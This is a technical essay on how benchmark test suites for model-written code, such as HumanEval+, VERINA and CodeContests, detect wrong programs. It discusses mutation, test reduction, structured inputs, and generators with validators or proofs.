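Bai and colleagues describe the drops of 10.59 and 24.34 as relative, but they are percentage points. The scores are consistent with a total of 189 tasks, in which case GPT-5.5 went from 183 accepted programs to 163, and from 130 accepted specifications to 84. Losing 20 of 183 programs is close to GPT-4's loss of 20 out of 145 on HumanEval+. Extra inputs can therefore still expose many errors in a much stronger model, at least in a language less common than Python. This conclusion assumes that VERINA's reference solutions are correct, because VeriScale takes its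 expected outputs from them.

Some specification results are ranges, because Lean can't always determine whether a specification accepts a test. Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 64.6% and 77.8% on VERINA and between 45.5% and 50.3% on VerinaPlus. Its score therefore fell by at least 14.3 points.

The program scores depend only on valid inputs and their correct outputs, so invalid inputs and adversarial wrong outputs played no part in GPT-5.5's fall of 10.59 points. The new valid inputs come from both GPT-5.3-Codex and mutation, and Bai and colleagues don't report a score without the mutated ones. The 10.59 points are therefore an upper limit on what mutation contributed.

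The 24.34-point fall for specifications can't be divided in the same way, because VeriScale enlarged all three kinds of test at once. Subtracting 10.59 from 24.34 would not give the share due to adversarial outputs, since a program and a specification can fail on the same input for different reasons. Mutation also affects the adversarial outputs, because VeriScale produces them by running wrong programs on partly mutated inputs.

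In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, a flawed specification correctly rejected VERINA's original wrong outputs but accepted the adversarial ones. More inputs would not have exposed the flaw if they had come only with correct outputs. VeriScale also keeps only wrong outputs that at least one specification has already accepted, so they are much harder to reject than random wrong answers. A specification that accepts one of them is still wrong, but the error is found largely because of the model that wrote the adversarial program.

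## How much of the detection depends on the number of mutated tests?

Suppose that a faulty program gives a wrong output on a fraction f of the inputs that a test generator can produce. If the generator draws n inputs independently, the fault escapes all n tests with probability

$$P(\text{escape})=(1-f)^n$$

| Share of inputs that trigger the fault | 10 tests | 100 tests | 764 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
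| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

HumanEval has about 10 tests per task and HumanEval+ has about 764. A few dozen tests usually catch a fault that one input in ten triggers, but a fault that one input in a thousand triggers escapes even 764 tests almost half the time. The larger suite helps most with faults that about one input in a hundred triggers.

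The fraction f depends on the generator as well as on the fault. ChatGPT's common-elements program (task 58) is correct for any two lists that contain only the numbers 0 to 7. If a generator uses only those numbers, f is 0 and no number of tests exposes the bug. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi et al., 2025) gives an example from programming contests, where programs must also be fast. The task is to sum the path lengths from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program that retraces each path is fast enough on random trees because they are shallow. It is too slow only on large, deep trees, such as a long chain of nodes with one child each, and random generation practically never produces such trees.

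A collection of wrong programs usually includes some that fail on many inputs and some that fail on few. In a set of 100, for example, 80 might fail on half of all inputs, 15 on a tenth and 5 on a hundredth. Ten independent tests would miss about 10 of the 100, nearly half of them from the group of 5. The first few tests therefore detect most wrong programs, and later tests help detect the small remainder that fail less often.

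Measured detection rates vary with this mixture. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) found that wrong model-written solutions to contest problems tend to fail many tests, so it hardly mattered which random subset of the tests was run. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, made the mixture harder. They discarded wrong submissions that failed more than 80% of a contest's official tests. For each problem, they then chose a small set of the remaining submissions whose failures overlapped as little as possible. On a sample of 100 problems, one test-generation method detected nearly all the wrong submissions in the full collection but only a little over half of those in the selected set.

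### Near-copies are not independent tests

The formula assumes independent inputs, but most mutated inputs are only a few steps away from a seed. For example, changing the 5 to 6 in the base input [5, 3, 2, 8] with [3, 2] creates a new test, but the shared elements are still 2 and 3, so ChatGPT's program again returns [2, 3]. A seed's close descendants often miss the same faults that the seed misses. When the seed does expose a fault, its descendants add nothing to detection, because one failed test is enough to reject a program.

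In the extreme case, either all inputs mutated from the same seed expose a fault or none do. A suite built from 30 seeds then has only 30 independent tests, however many inputs it contains, and has a 74% chance of missing a fault with f = 1%.

For less extreme cases, Ma and colleagues use a formula from survey statistics for the effective number of tests:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

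Here ρ is the average correlation between two tests in whether they detect an error. It is 0 for independent tests and 1 for tests that always agree. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces 764 tests to the equivalent of 89. A fault with f = 1% then escapes with probability 41%, instead of 0.05%. As n grows, the effective number of tests approaches 1/ρ, which is 100 in this example, so the escape probability never falls below 37%. These probabilities are approximate because the formula matches the variance in the number of failed tests, which doesn't fully determine the chance that none fail. The value of ρ for HumanEval+ is unknown.

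The detection rates in Ma and colleagues' comparison do level off quickly. With the EvalPlus-style method, 20 tests per problem detected 67.5% of the wrong programs and 50 tests detected 71.1%. If all tests were independent and all wrong programs had the same f, the share that escaped would have fallen from 32.5% to

$$0.325^{50/20}\approx 6\%$$

It fell only to 28.9%. Correlation between tests or a mixture of common and rare faults could explain this, and these two figures aren't enough to distinguish between them.

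Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence of correlation. They scored random tests by the share of problems on which a suite catches every known wrong program, averaged over suite sizes up to 50. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, tests from two different language models scored 0.20 and 0.17 separately, and a mixture of the two scored 0.26. A mixture of independent tests of similar quality would have scored near the separate results, so tests from different models seem to overlap less in what they miss than tests from the same model.

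### Choosing a small subset of tests

If many tests duplicate each other, a benchmark can discard most of them and run faster. Liu and colleagues define test-suite reduction in terms of a set R of requirements, such as "detect this wrong program". A reduced suite must meet every requirement that the full suite T meets:

$$\forall r\in R:\;\big(\exists\, t\in T:\ t\text{ meets }r\big)\Rightarrow\big(\exists\, t'\in T_{\text{red}}:\ t'\text{ meets }r\big)$$

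Finding the smallest test suite that meets every requirement is the set-cover problem, which has no known fast exact method. EvalPlus uses a greedy method that repeatedly picks the test that meets the most remaining requirements.

Here is a small example with five wrong programs for task 58. Program A, from ChatGPT, loses the sort order. B keeps duplicates from the first list, C sorts in descending order, D returns None if the lists share nothing, and E returns the elements of either list.

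| Test | Input | Correct output | Wrong programs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | D, E |
| 2 | [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | C, E |
| 3 | [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | A, C |
| 4 | [2, 2, 3] and [2, 3] | [2, 3] | B, C |
| 5 | [8, 8, 1] and [8, 1, 4] | [1, 8] | A, B, C, E |

The greedy method starts with test 5, which detects four programs. That leaves only D, which test 1 detects, so two of the five tests are enough. Without test 5 in the pool, the smallest subset would have three tests (1, 3 and 4). A larger pool can therefore lead to a smaller reduced suite.

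The greedy method doesn't always find the smallest subset. Suppose one test detects programs 1, 2, 4 and 5, another detects 1, 2 and 3, and another detects 4, 5 and 6. The greedy method first picks the test that detects four programs and then needs both of the others, although those two alone would have been enough.

A reduced suite is also guaranteed to detect only the faults used to choose it. A sixth program might wrongly return an empty list whenever the two input lists are identical. Test 3 would detect it, but the reduced suite no longer contains that test. Bai and colleagues keep some spare tests in VerinaLite by filling a fixed budget with more of the tests that detect the most wrong programs.

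EvalPlus uses three kinds of requirement:

- **Branch coverage.** The reduced suite must run every branch of the reference solution that the full suite runs.
- **Program mutants.** It must detect every deliberately altered copy of the reference solution that the full suite detects.
- **Wrong model-written solutions.** It must detect every wrong program from a collection of language-model answers that the full suite detects.

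Luo and colleagues show how to calculate an upper limit on the number of tests needed. They put the results in a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test, and write 1 where the program fails the test and 0 where it passes. Their example has four programs and four tests:

| | Test a | Test b | Test c | Test d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
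| Program 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The limit is the rank of this table, the largest number of columns where none is a weighted sum of the others. Here the rank is 3 because column c is the sum of columns a and b, so tests a, b and d are enough. A program that passes all three has zeros in those columns, so any weighted sum of them is also zero, and the program passes test c.

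Grading can need even fewer tests than the rank. Tests c and d together detect all four programs, although Luo and colleagues call test c redundant. Test c can't distinguish program 1 from program 2, which matters for diagnosing errors but not for rejecting wrong programs.

Luo and colleagues applied this to 877 contest problems. The rank was mostly below 20 and averaged 10.7, although they excluded problems with a rank below 5. So even for contest problems, one or two dozen well-chosen tests can detect every known wrong program that the full official suite detects. But calculating the rank or choosing the tests requires first running the wrong programs on the full suite.

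### Sixteen tests instead of 764

Liu and colleagues' reduced suite, HumanEval+ mini, averages 16.1 tests per task, about 47 times fewer than HumanEval+. It includes the base tests, which average 9.6 per task, so the reduction kept only six or seven new tests per task.

For each of 19 models, Liu and colleagues chose the reduced suite's tests without using that model's programs (leave-one-out validation), because tests chosen using a model's own wrong programs would be certain to detect them. The table gives GPT-4's score on each suite with greedy decoding, and the number of programs that passed the base tests but failed that suite. The numbers of programs are calculated from the published percentages.

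| Suite | Tests per task | GPT-4's score | GPT-4 programs rejected | Rejected, all 19 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base tests | 9.6 | 88.4% | – | – |
| Reduced by branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 | 19 |
| Reduced by program mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 | 26 |
| Reduced by wrong solutions | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 | 95 |
| Reduced by all three | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 | 96 |
| Extended tests | 764.1 | 76.2% | 20 | 105 |

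With all three requirements, the reduced suite made 96 of the 105 additional rejections, or 91%. The requirement based on wrong model-written solutions accounted for nearly all of these. A suite reduced using coverage alone made 18% of the additional rejections, and one using program mutants alone made 25%.

Coverage does poorly because a test can run faulty code without producing a wrong output. ChatGPT's program for task 58 has no branches, so any valid input covers it completely, but most inputs don't expose its bug. The base tests also seem to run most branches of the reference solutions already, since the coverage requirement added fewer than two tests per task.

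Program mutants are a weak requirement for a similar reason. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) used mutmut, which alters Python programs by fixed rules, to make 2,841 mutants of HumanEval's solutions. The base tests already detected 83% of the 1,778 mutants that ran properly, so those mutants give no reason to add tests.

Most of the extended tests are therefore redundant once the useful ones are known. But Liu and colleagues identified those by running wrong programs on the whole pool, so their result doesn't show that generating 16 tests would have been enough. They don't report how well 16 randomly chosen tests would detect wrong programs, or how detection changes as the pool grows.

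The leave-one-out procedure is also lenient, because many of the models are closely related. When Liu and colleagues tested the 6-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, for example, they could still use wrong programs from its 2-billion and 16-billion versions to choose the tests. The reduced suite missed 6 of the 36 programs from GPT-4 and ChatGPT that the full suite rejected, compared with 3 of 69 from the other 17 models. Wrong programs from weaker models thus seem less reliable for choosing tests that catch stronger models' errors, and a suite reduced with the models of 2023 may miss more of the errors that newer models make.

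### The missing comparison with seeds alone

Liu and colleagues don't compare the complete suite with one made of only the base tests and ChatGPT's seeds. The seeds alone might have detected all 20 GPT-4 programs or none of them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop is due to mutation.

This gap matters more because the reduced suite succeeded. Only six or seven new tests per task accounted for most of the detection, and the 30 or so seeds could in principle have supplied them all. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the tests they kept were seeds rather than mutated inputs.

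A proper comparison would need several suites for the same programs:

| Suite | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Base tests and ChatGPT's seeds | Detection without mutation |
| Base tests and mutations of the base tests | Detection without model-written seeds |
| Base tests, seeds and mutations of both | Detection with both methods combined |
| Base tests and 1,000 model-written inputs | Whether a similar number of unmutated inputs does as well |

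The suite without model-written seeds matters because Liu and colleagues' poster, like their slides, includes the base inputs in the pool that EvalPlus mutates.

Later studies that use the method don't isolate the effect of the number of mutated tests. Ma and colleagues compared complete test-generation methods, and Bai and colleagues enlarged VERINA with model-written and mutated inputs at the same time. The closest evidence comes from Valentin and colleagues, who gained only six percentage points from a hundred times as many mutated inputs, but their method misses errors that all of a model's programs share.

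### Faulty programs written to pass the base tests

The models in Liu and colleagues' experiment were trying to write correct programs, whereas Kiele and colleagues asked five models for deliberately faulty ones. Each model received the task description, the reference solution and the base tests, and had to introduce a subtle bug that affected valid inputs but that no base test would catch. It had one attempt per task and could not run the code. A second version of the prompt left out the base tests. The table shows how often the resulting program passed the base tests and failed at least one extended test.

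| Model | HumanEval, tests shown | HumanEval, tests hidden | MBPP, tests shown | MBPP, tests hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.8% | 12.2% | 79.1% | 23.0% |
| GPT 5.1 Codex Mini | 81.1% | 11.6% | 73.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 20.7% | 72.5% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.5% | 17.1% | 57.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 31.7% | 5.5% | 38.9% | 9.5% |

The study's abstract gives results only for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeded on 144 of the 164 HumanEval tasks and 299 of the 378 MBPP tasks. So on nearly nine in ten HumanEval tasks, a capable model can find a gap in the base tests in one attempt, and the extended tests at least partly close that gap.

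Ordinary errors fall into these gaps much less often. When Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't see the HumanEval tests, the base tests detected 143 of its 164 faulty programs, the extended tests detected another 20, and both missed one. The base suite, with about ten tests per task, is therefore enough to catch most bugs that don't target the tests. The much larger extended suite matters more when a program's errors are concentrated on inputs the base tests don't cover.

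Kiele and colleagues also measured what share of the extended tests each faulty program failed. Among programs that had passed the base tests, the median was roughly 10% to 30%, depending on the model and prompt. By the escape formula, detecting a fault with 95% probability takes 29 tests if f is 10% and 9 if f is 30%. The formula works well for tests drawn at random from a finished suite, even if some are near-copies, because the draws are independent. A few dozen randomly chosen extended tests would therefore usually catch a typical fault in this study, and the hundreds of others matter only for faults that fewer tests expose.

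With Gemini 3.1 Pro and the base tests shown, programs escaped detection by both suites on 9 HumanEval tasks (5.5%) and 56 MBPP tasks (14.8%). Kiele or a co-author checked all 65 programs by hand.

| Result of the manual check | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine fault that the extended tests missed | 7 | 42 |
| Fault only under one reading of an unclear description | 0 | 7 |
| No fault on valid inputs | 2 | 7 |

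So about three quarters of the programs that escaped detection were actually faulty. If every program that failed an extended test was also faulty, the extended tests detected 95% of the faulty programs that passed HumanEval's base tests and 88% of those that passed MBPP's. MBPP+ has about a seventh as many tests per task as HumanEval+, which may contribute to its lower detection rate, but the tasks and faults also differ.

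Some of the labels are uncertain because only one person did the check. In HumanEval's task 18, a function must count how often one string occurs in another, and the extended tests never ask it to count an empty string. Kiele and colleagues classify this as a genuine gap in the tests, although the task description doesn't define how often an empty string occurs in another string.

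## Where does mutation by type fail on structured inputs?

HumanEval's functions mostly take numbers, strings and short lists. On those tasks, the extended tests caught nearly all the bugs in Gemini 3.1 Pro's code that the base tests had missed. Many other programs need inputs whose parts must fit together, such as a timetable with real dates or a road map in which every road joins two existing towns.

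### What a data type leaves out

An input's semantic structure consists of the conditions that its data type doesn't express. For example, brackets may have to balance, a word may have to be a palindrome, or a number k may have to be at most the length of a list. A directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows, may have to be acyclic, meaning no path of arrows leads back to its start.

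Type rules ignore these conditions and satisfy them only by chance. How often they do so varies a lot, as a count of all single mutations of some small inputs shows:

| Input | Condition | Mutation | Still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12-31-1999" | Date in the form mm-dd-yyyy | Remove or repeat a substring | 0 of 55 substrings |
| "(()())" | Balanced brackets | Remove or repeat a substring | 5 of 21 substrings |
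| Arrows 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 | Acyclic, points numbered 1 to 4 | Add or subtract 1 anywhere | 4 of 12 |
| "level" | Palindrome | Remove or repeat a substring | 7 of 15 substrings |
| (12, 31, 1999) | Date that exists | Add or subtract 1 anywhere | 3 of 6 |
| [5, 3, 8] and k = 3 | k between 1 and the list's length | Remove or repeat an element, or add or subtract 1 anywhere | 10 of 14 |

EvalPlus's string rules only remove or repeat substrings, because mutating a substring also means removing or repeating part of it.

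The table lists the same date as text and as three numbers, with very different results. The text has a fixed length, so every removal or repetition breaks the format. With three numbers, half of the six mutations produce a valid date, and all six do for a date in the middle of June. How much of an input's structure its type expresses therefore depends on how the task represents the input.

### Balanced brackets

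A string of round brackets is balanced if every closing bracket has its own opening bracket before it and no opening bracket is left over. Any change to a single character breaks this balance. Removing or repeating a bracket leaves an odd number of them, and reversing a bracket leaves two more of one kind than the other.

Longer substrings can work. Define the depth at a point in the string as the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. For (()()) the depths are:

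| Characters read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A substring has equally many opening and closing brackets exactly when the depth is the same before and after it. Removing or repeating such a substring doesn't change the depth of anything that follows, so the string stays balanced. With any other substring, the final depth is no longer 0. Counting the suitable substrings therefore means counting pairs of equal depths. Depth 0 occurs twice, depth 1 three times and depth 2 twice, which gives

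$$\binom22+\binom32+\binom22=1+3+1=5$$

of the 6 × 7 / 2 = 21 substrings. The five are the whole string, the inner(), each of the two inner pairs, and the )( between them.

If every substring is equally likely, about one mutation in four is valid, so 1,000 valid mutations take about 4,200 attempts. A computer can make that many in almost no time. But the valid mutations resemble each other. The five removals and five repetitions give only six different strings, one of which is empty.

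Mutation also favours flat strings over nested ones. In a string with ten pairs side by side, 10 of every 21 substrings are suitable, compared with 1 in 21 when the ten pairs are inside each other. Flat strings gain valid descendants about ten times as fast and gradually fill the pool.

Repeating or removing a substring also cannot make a string of brackets more deeply nested. A repeated substring passes through the same depths as the original, and a removal only takes depths away. HumanEval's task 6 asks for the deepest level of nesting in groups of brackets. If no seed is more than three levels deep, these rules never produce a fourth level, however long the loop runs, so a program that fails only at depth 4 would pass every test. Ingredient reuse can overcome this limit, because replacing an inner () with the fragment (()) adds a level.

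### Invalid tests, wasted attempts and unreachable inputs

Mutation can fail on structured inputs in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

When the filter is missing or too loose, invalid inputs can become tests, and correct solutions can be wrongly rejected. More mutation makes this worse, since a program has to pass every test.

Valid inputs can also be so rare that time runs out before filtering finds enough of them. EvalPlus allows an hour per task. If each attempt takes a millisecond, that is enough time for 3.6 million attempts, so one success in 3,600 yields 1,000 inputs. If each attempt takes a second because the contract is slow to check, 28% must succeed.

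Finally, mutation may never produce some valid inputs, whatever the budget. The deeper brackets are one example. Another comes from programming contests, which pass inputs to programs as text. The first line often gives the number of elements in the list on the second line. Making the list longer requires changing both lines, but a single mutation changes only one. The filter correctly rejects the result, so the list keeps the length it had in the seed.

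Mutation often can't produce large inputs even without such a format. EvalPlus's list rules add one element at a time, so growing a list from 10 elements to 100,000 takes 99,990 additions, but the typical input is only three or four mutations from its seed. Strings can grow faster, but going from 10 characters to 100,000 would still take at least 14 doublings in a row. Tests therefore miss programs that are correct but too slow. For example, a program that compares every pair of elements makes 45 comparisons for 10 elements and about 5 billion for 100,000.

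### Mutated tests in CodeContests

Li, Choi and colleagues used mutation on contest problems in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), a year before EvalPlus. Their dataset, CodeContests, has 13,610 problems with human solutions labelled correct or incorrect. They needed more tests because the contest site Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters.

Li and colleagues' generator flips bits in binary inputs, raises or lowers whole numbers at random, and swaps or changes characters in strings. It checks each new input without contracts, by running 30 correct solutions and keeping the input only if all 30 produce the same output. It stops at 200 tests per problem or after 10 hours of processor time. They report that complex input formats kept 6.3% of problems below 200 tests. This share can only describe the validation and test problems, which average more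 than 190 generated tests, because the training problems, which make up 98% of the dataset, average 79.

To measure the effect, they took 50 validation problems that one of their models had solved according to the tests and checked one accepted solution to each by hand.

| Version of the dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted solutions that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without generated tests or filtering | 12.4 | 62% (31 of 50) | 88% (44 of 50) |
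| Final | 203.7 | 4% (2 of 50) | 46% (23 of 50) |

The fall from 31 wrong solutions to 2 is far too large to be chance, though with only 50 solutions the true final rate of wrong solutions could be anywhere between about 1% and 14%. The fall can't all be credited to mutation, because Li and colleagues also removed problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all had the same output.

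Slow programs remained common in the final version, where 21 of the 48 solutions that gave right answers were too slow for the contest. This is probably because none of the mutation rules makes an input longer. A text of 400 characters holds about 200 one-digit numbers, whereas Li and colleagues' main example problem allows strings of 100,000 letters.

The manual check covered only solutions that the tests had accepted, so it couldn't reveal whether the new tests rejected correct ones. Agreement between 30 programs is weak evidence that an input is valid. Suppose that a graph problem's first line promises two arrows but three follow. Most programs read two, ignore the third and agree on the answer. A correct program that reads to the end of the file may give a different one. If 2% of correct programs differ from the rest in this way, the chance that a random sample of 30 contains none of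 them is

$$0.98^{30}\approx 55\%$$

The input then becomes a test that rejects 2% of correct programs. A few dozen such tests could reject many more, if each rejects different programs.

### Grading 1.72 million submissions again

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, measured how many correct programs the dataset's tests reject. They used 10,166 of the problems and sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect human submissions for each, 1.72 million in total. For each problem they computed two rates:

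$$\text{true positive rate}=\frac{\text{correct programs accepted}}{\text{all correct programs}}\qquad \text{true negative rate}=\frac{\text{wrong programs rejected}}{\text{all wrong programs}}$$

A low true positive rate usually means that the tests are faulty, and a low true negative rate means that they leave gaps.

On more than 4,000 problems, the CodeContests tests had a true positive rate of at most 10% and a true negative rate of at least 90%. These tests reject nearly every program, correct or not. Their high true negative rates don't show that they are good tests, since a test that rejects everything scores 100%. Even if the tests for all the other problems accepted every correct submission, the average true positive rate would be at most about 65%.

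Wang and colleagues name invalid inputs as one of two main causes. They ran validators, programs that check whether an input meets a problem's constraints, on all 1.18 million generated tests, and 67.1% passed. The published version of the paper concludes that about one-third of the tests in CodeContests are incorrect. A language model wrote the validators, so this share is an estimate.

The other cause is a missing checker, a program that decides whether an output is right when several answers are possible. For example, an acyclic graph can have many topological orderings (orderings of the points in which every arrow leads forwards), but CodeContests accepts only the stored one. About a quarter of Codeforces problems have several right answers.

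The two causes are hard to separate. If the same 30 correct programs approved every mutated test of a problem, all 30 pass those tests, and 90% of the other correct programs would be very unlikely to fail them. That suggests missing checkers, which can make correct programs fail even on the contests' original tests. But more than 4,000 problems is 39% of the total, well above a quarter, so missing checkers alone probably don't explain all of them. Invalid tests could explain the rest if the 30 programs varied from test to test. If each of 80 tests rejected a random 2.8% of correct programs, together they would reject 90%, yet each test would have a 42% chance of passing the agreement check.

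These results don't contradict the 4% that Li and colleagues found, because they looked for wrong programs among accepted solutions to validation problems, while most of the rejected correct programs belong to training problems.

The results do not apply directly to HumanEval+ either. Wang and colleagues describe the mutation in CodeContests as similar to EvalPlus's, and both change values in small steps. But EvalPlus also checks each input against a hand-written contract, and a Python function's arguments have a simpler format than a contest's text files. The one-third figure therefore shows what can happen when inputs are mutated without contracts.

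### What contracts and ingredients can repair

Contracts address invalid tests directly, but someone has to write the contracts and correct the mistakes in them. Contracts also can't make mutation produce valid inputs more often or generate valid inputs that it couldn't before.

Ingredient reuse can, and it takes no extra work per task. Suppose a date consists of separate numbers and EvalPlus combines the month of one valid date with the day of another. The result is wrong only if a 31st lands in a month with 30 days, or a 29th, 30th or 31st lands in February. If all days of an ordinary year are equally likely, this happens in

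$$\frac{120\cdot 7+28\cdot 29}{365^2}\approx1.2\%$$

of cases. The first product pairs the 120 days in 30-day months with the seven dates a year that fall on a 31st. The second pairs February's 28 days with the 29 dates that fall on a 29th, 30th or 31st.

This works because month and day are nearly independent. Ingredients help less when a condition involves the whole input. For example, the graphs 1→2 and 2→1 are both acyclic, but adding the arrow of one to the other creates a cycle. Liu and colleagues give no figures for how well ingredients preserve such conditions.

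### Generators with validators

Wang and colleagues replaced the mutated tests with the output of generators, programs that build inputs for one particular problem. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads the problem, lists the constraints and likely mistakes, and writes a generator whose settings control the size and kind of input.
2. It also writes about 20 commands that run the generator with different settings, from small inputs to large ones and special cases.
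3. A model writes a validator for the same problem. If the validator rejects one of the problem's own sample inputs, the model has to correct it.
4. The validator checks every generated input. Its error messages, such as the line number of a violation, go back to the model, which revises the generator until all inputs pass.

A correct solution then supplies the expected outputs, and a model chooses or writes a checker for each problem. Running the commands again with new random numbers produces more tests.

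A generator can avoid all three failures. For acyclic graphs, it can draw arrows only from lower-numbered points to higher-numbered ones, so no cycle can arise and no attempt is wasted. It can also generate a graph with a million points, which is far too long for a language model to write out directly.

The smallest version of CodeContests+ has 25 tests per problem, a quarter as many as CodeContests, but it has over 80% more problems on which both rates reach the thresholds that Wang and colleagues set. With 98 tests per problem, CodeContests+ has almost twice as many such problems as CodeContests. This gain comes from both the better inputs and the new checkers.

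The method needs a model-written generator and validator for every problem, and for some problems a model-written checker, and any of these programs can be wrong. If a validator overlooks a constraint, the sample inputs still pass, and nothing in the procedure reveals the mistake. Human experts make such mistakes too. Wang and colleagues mention an incorrect test in the 2007 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Measuring the quality of the tests took more than 300 million program runs on 25,000 processor cores.

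Known solutions can reveal some of the remaining mistakes. In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) run each problem's tests on its labelled solutions and show the model which correct programs failed and which wrong ones passed. The model then revises the generator and its commands. With about 40 tests per problem, the average true positive rate is 89.4% and the average true negative rate is 90.9%. They report that these tests distinguish correct programs from wrong ones better than those in CodeContests and CodeContests+.

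The comparison probably favours Cai and colleagues' method somewhat, because the solutions that guided the revisions seem to come from the same pool as those in the evaluation. The method also needs many labelled programs, about 900 per problem on average. Even after the revisions, the tests reject about one correct program in ten.

Other recent generators have similar reported accuracy, although on different collections of problems and programs. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reaches a true positive rate of 91.4% and a true negative rate of 87.8%. *AetherCode* (2025) combines automatic generation with expert work and reaches 100% on both, but only for the solutions collected for the benchmark, so a new wrong program could still pass.

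### Generators with a proof

A validator checks inputs one at a time, whereas *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a generator can't produce an invalid input. The benchmark has 1,006 contest problems in Rust, each with a precondition in a formal language. For example, the precondition for searching a sorted list allows at most 100,000 numbers, limits the size of each number, and requires each number to be at least as large as the one before it.

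A language model writes the generator, whose output must satisfy the precondition. Verus, a tool that proves properties of Rust programs, then has to prove that every input the generator can produce does so. The resulting suites average 246 valid inputs per problem and run 99.6% of the lines in the reference solutions. High coverage doesn't guarantee that the suites catch wrong programs, as the weak results of the coverage-based subset of HumanEval+ showed.

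The proof is only as reliable as the precondition, which human experts have to check, and at least two reviewed each problem. Xie and colleagues had to leave out problems that need decimal numbers or certain data structures, because Verus supports only part of Rust. The extra burden was small for them, because their benchmark tests whether models can write formal specifications, so they needed correct ones anyway. Writing preconditions just to generate tests would be much harder to justify.

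### Inputs that expose slow programs

*Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (2024) introduced EvalPerf, a benchmark of 121 tasks for measuring program efficiency. A language model writes an input generator whose only setting is scale. EvalPerf raises the scale step by step until the program runs out of time or memory. It then compares the speed of new solutions with that of reference solutions of varying efficiency.

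Input size is easy to control, but it isn't always what makes a program slow. In *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of quicksort, which usually sorts n elements in time proportional to n log n. Simple versions take time proportional to n² on a reverse-sorted list, which a generator of long random lists would almost never produce. Some model-written generators ignore scale altogether. For a problem with three small numbers as input, one always returned 99, 100 and 10,000.

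Yang and colleagues built WEDGE, a tool that looks for what makes each program slow. It compares two similar inputs, one fast and one slow, and counts how often each line runs. A language model uses the counts to suggest conditions that make the program slow, such as "the list is in reverse order", and inserts checks for them into the code. The fuzzer AFL++ then mutates inputs and favours those that reach a new check.

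AFL++ normally flips bits and bytes, which breaks most structured inputs. WEDGE therefore has the model write a mutator for each task and tries it out for three minutes. If the mutator crashes or finds no new inputs, the model repairs it. About 80% of the mutators worked at the first attempt and 83% after repairs, but a working mutator can still produce invalid inputs. In the example Yang and colleagues print, the third number must not exceed 10,000, but the mutator adds up to 500 to it without capping the result. WEDGE catches such inputs by running a model-written validator and requiring 95% of the correct solutions to agree.

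Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 154 problems and 33,020 programs. The table shows how many processor instructions the programs needed, as a multiple of the number they needed on the CodeContests tests.

| Source of the inputs | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| WEDGE | 1.65 | 363 |
| WEDGE without the inserted checks | 1.13 | 159 |
| WEDGE with AFL++'s own mutations | 0.99 | 12 |
| Generator that scales the input, as in EvalPerf | 1.63 | 146 |
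| Generator that a model writes from the problem alone | 1.52 | 275 |

AFL++'s own mutations did not slow the typical program, so the task-specific mutator was essential. The comparison did not include type-aware mutation, which would produce more valid inputs than random byte changes but would have the same trouble producing large ones.

Scaling the input was almost as good as WEDGE for the typical program, and WEDGE's advantage was mainly in extreme cases. This comparison depends on the measure, however, since programs executed a median of 75 million instructions on WEDGE's inputs and 44 million on the scaled ones. On problems with all inputs under a kilobyte, WEDGE's median slowdown was only 1.01, which suggests that small inputs rarely expose slow programs, however carefully they are chosen.

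Better inputs can change conclusions about code. Yang and colleagues tested a model that rewrites programs to make them faster. Only 4.4% of the rewritten programs needed at least 10% fewer instructions on the CodeContests tests, compared with 30.4% on WEDGE's inputs.

WEDGE requires the most resources of these methods. It fuzzes up to ten solutions per problem for an hour each, uses several rounds of model output, and needs existing inputs from which to find a fast one and a slow one. AFL++ also limits inputs to one megabyte by default, which Yang and colleagues raised to ten. EvalPerf needs only one generator per task and is the better first choice if input size makes the programs slow.

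### Mutating the choices behind an input

Mutation and generators can also work together. In a generator-based fuzzer, the generator builds an input from a series of random choices, and the fuzzer mutates the choices instead of the finished input. A generator for balanced brackets could look like this:

```python
def brackets(choices):
    text, depth = "", 0
    left = len(choices) // 2   # opening brackets still to write
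    for c in choices:
        if left > 0 and (c == "open" or depth == 0):
            text, depth, left = text + "(", depth + 1, left - 1
        else:
            text, depth = text + ")", depth - 1
    return text
```

An even number of choices always produces a balanced string. The choices open, open, close, open, close, close give (()()). Changing the third choice to "open" gives ((())), which is one level deeper. EvalPlus's string rules can't turn (()()) into ((())) in any number of steps.

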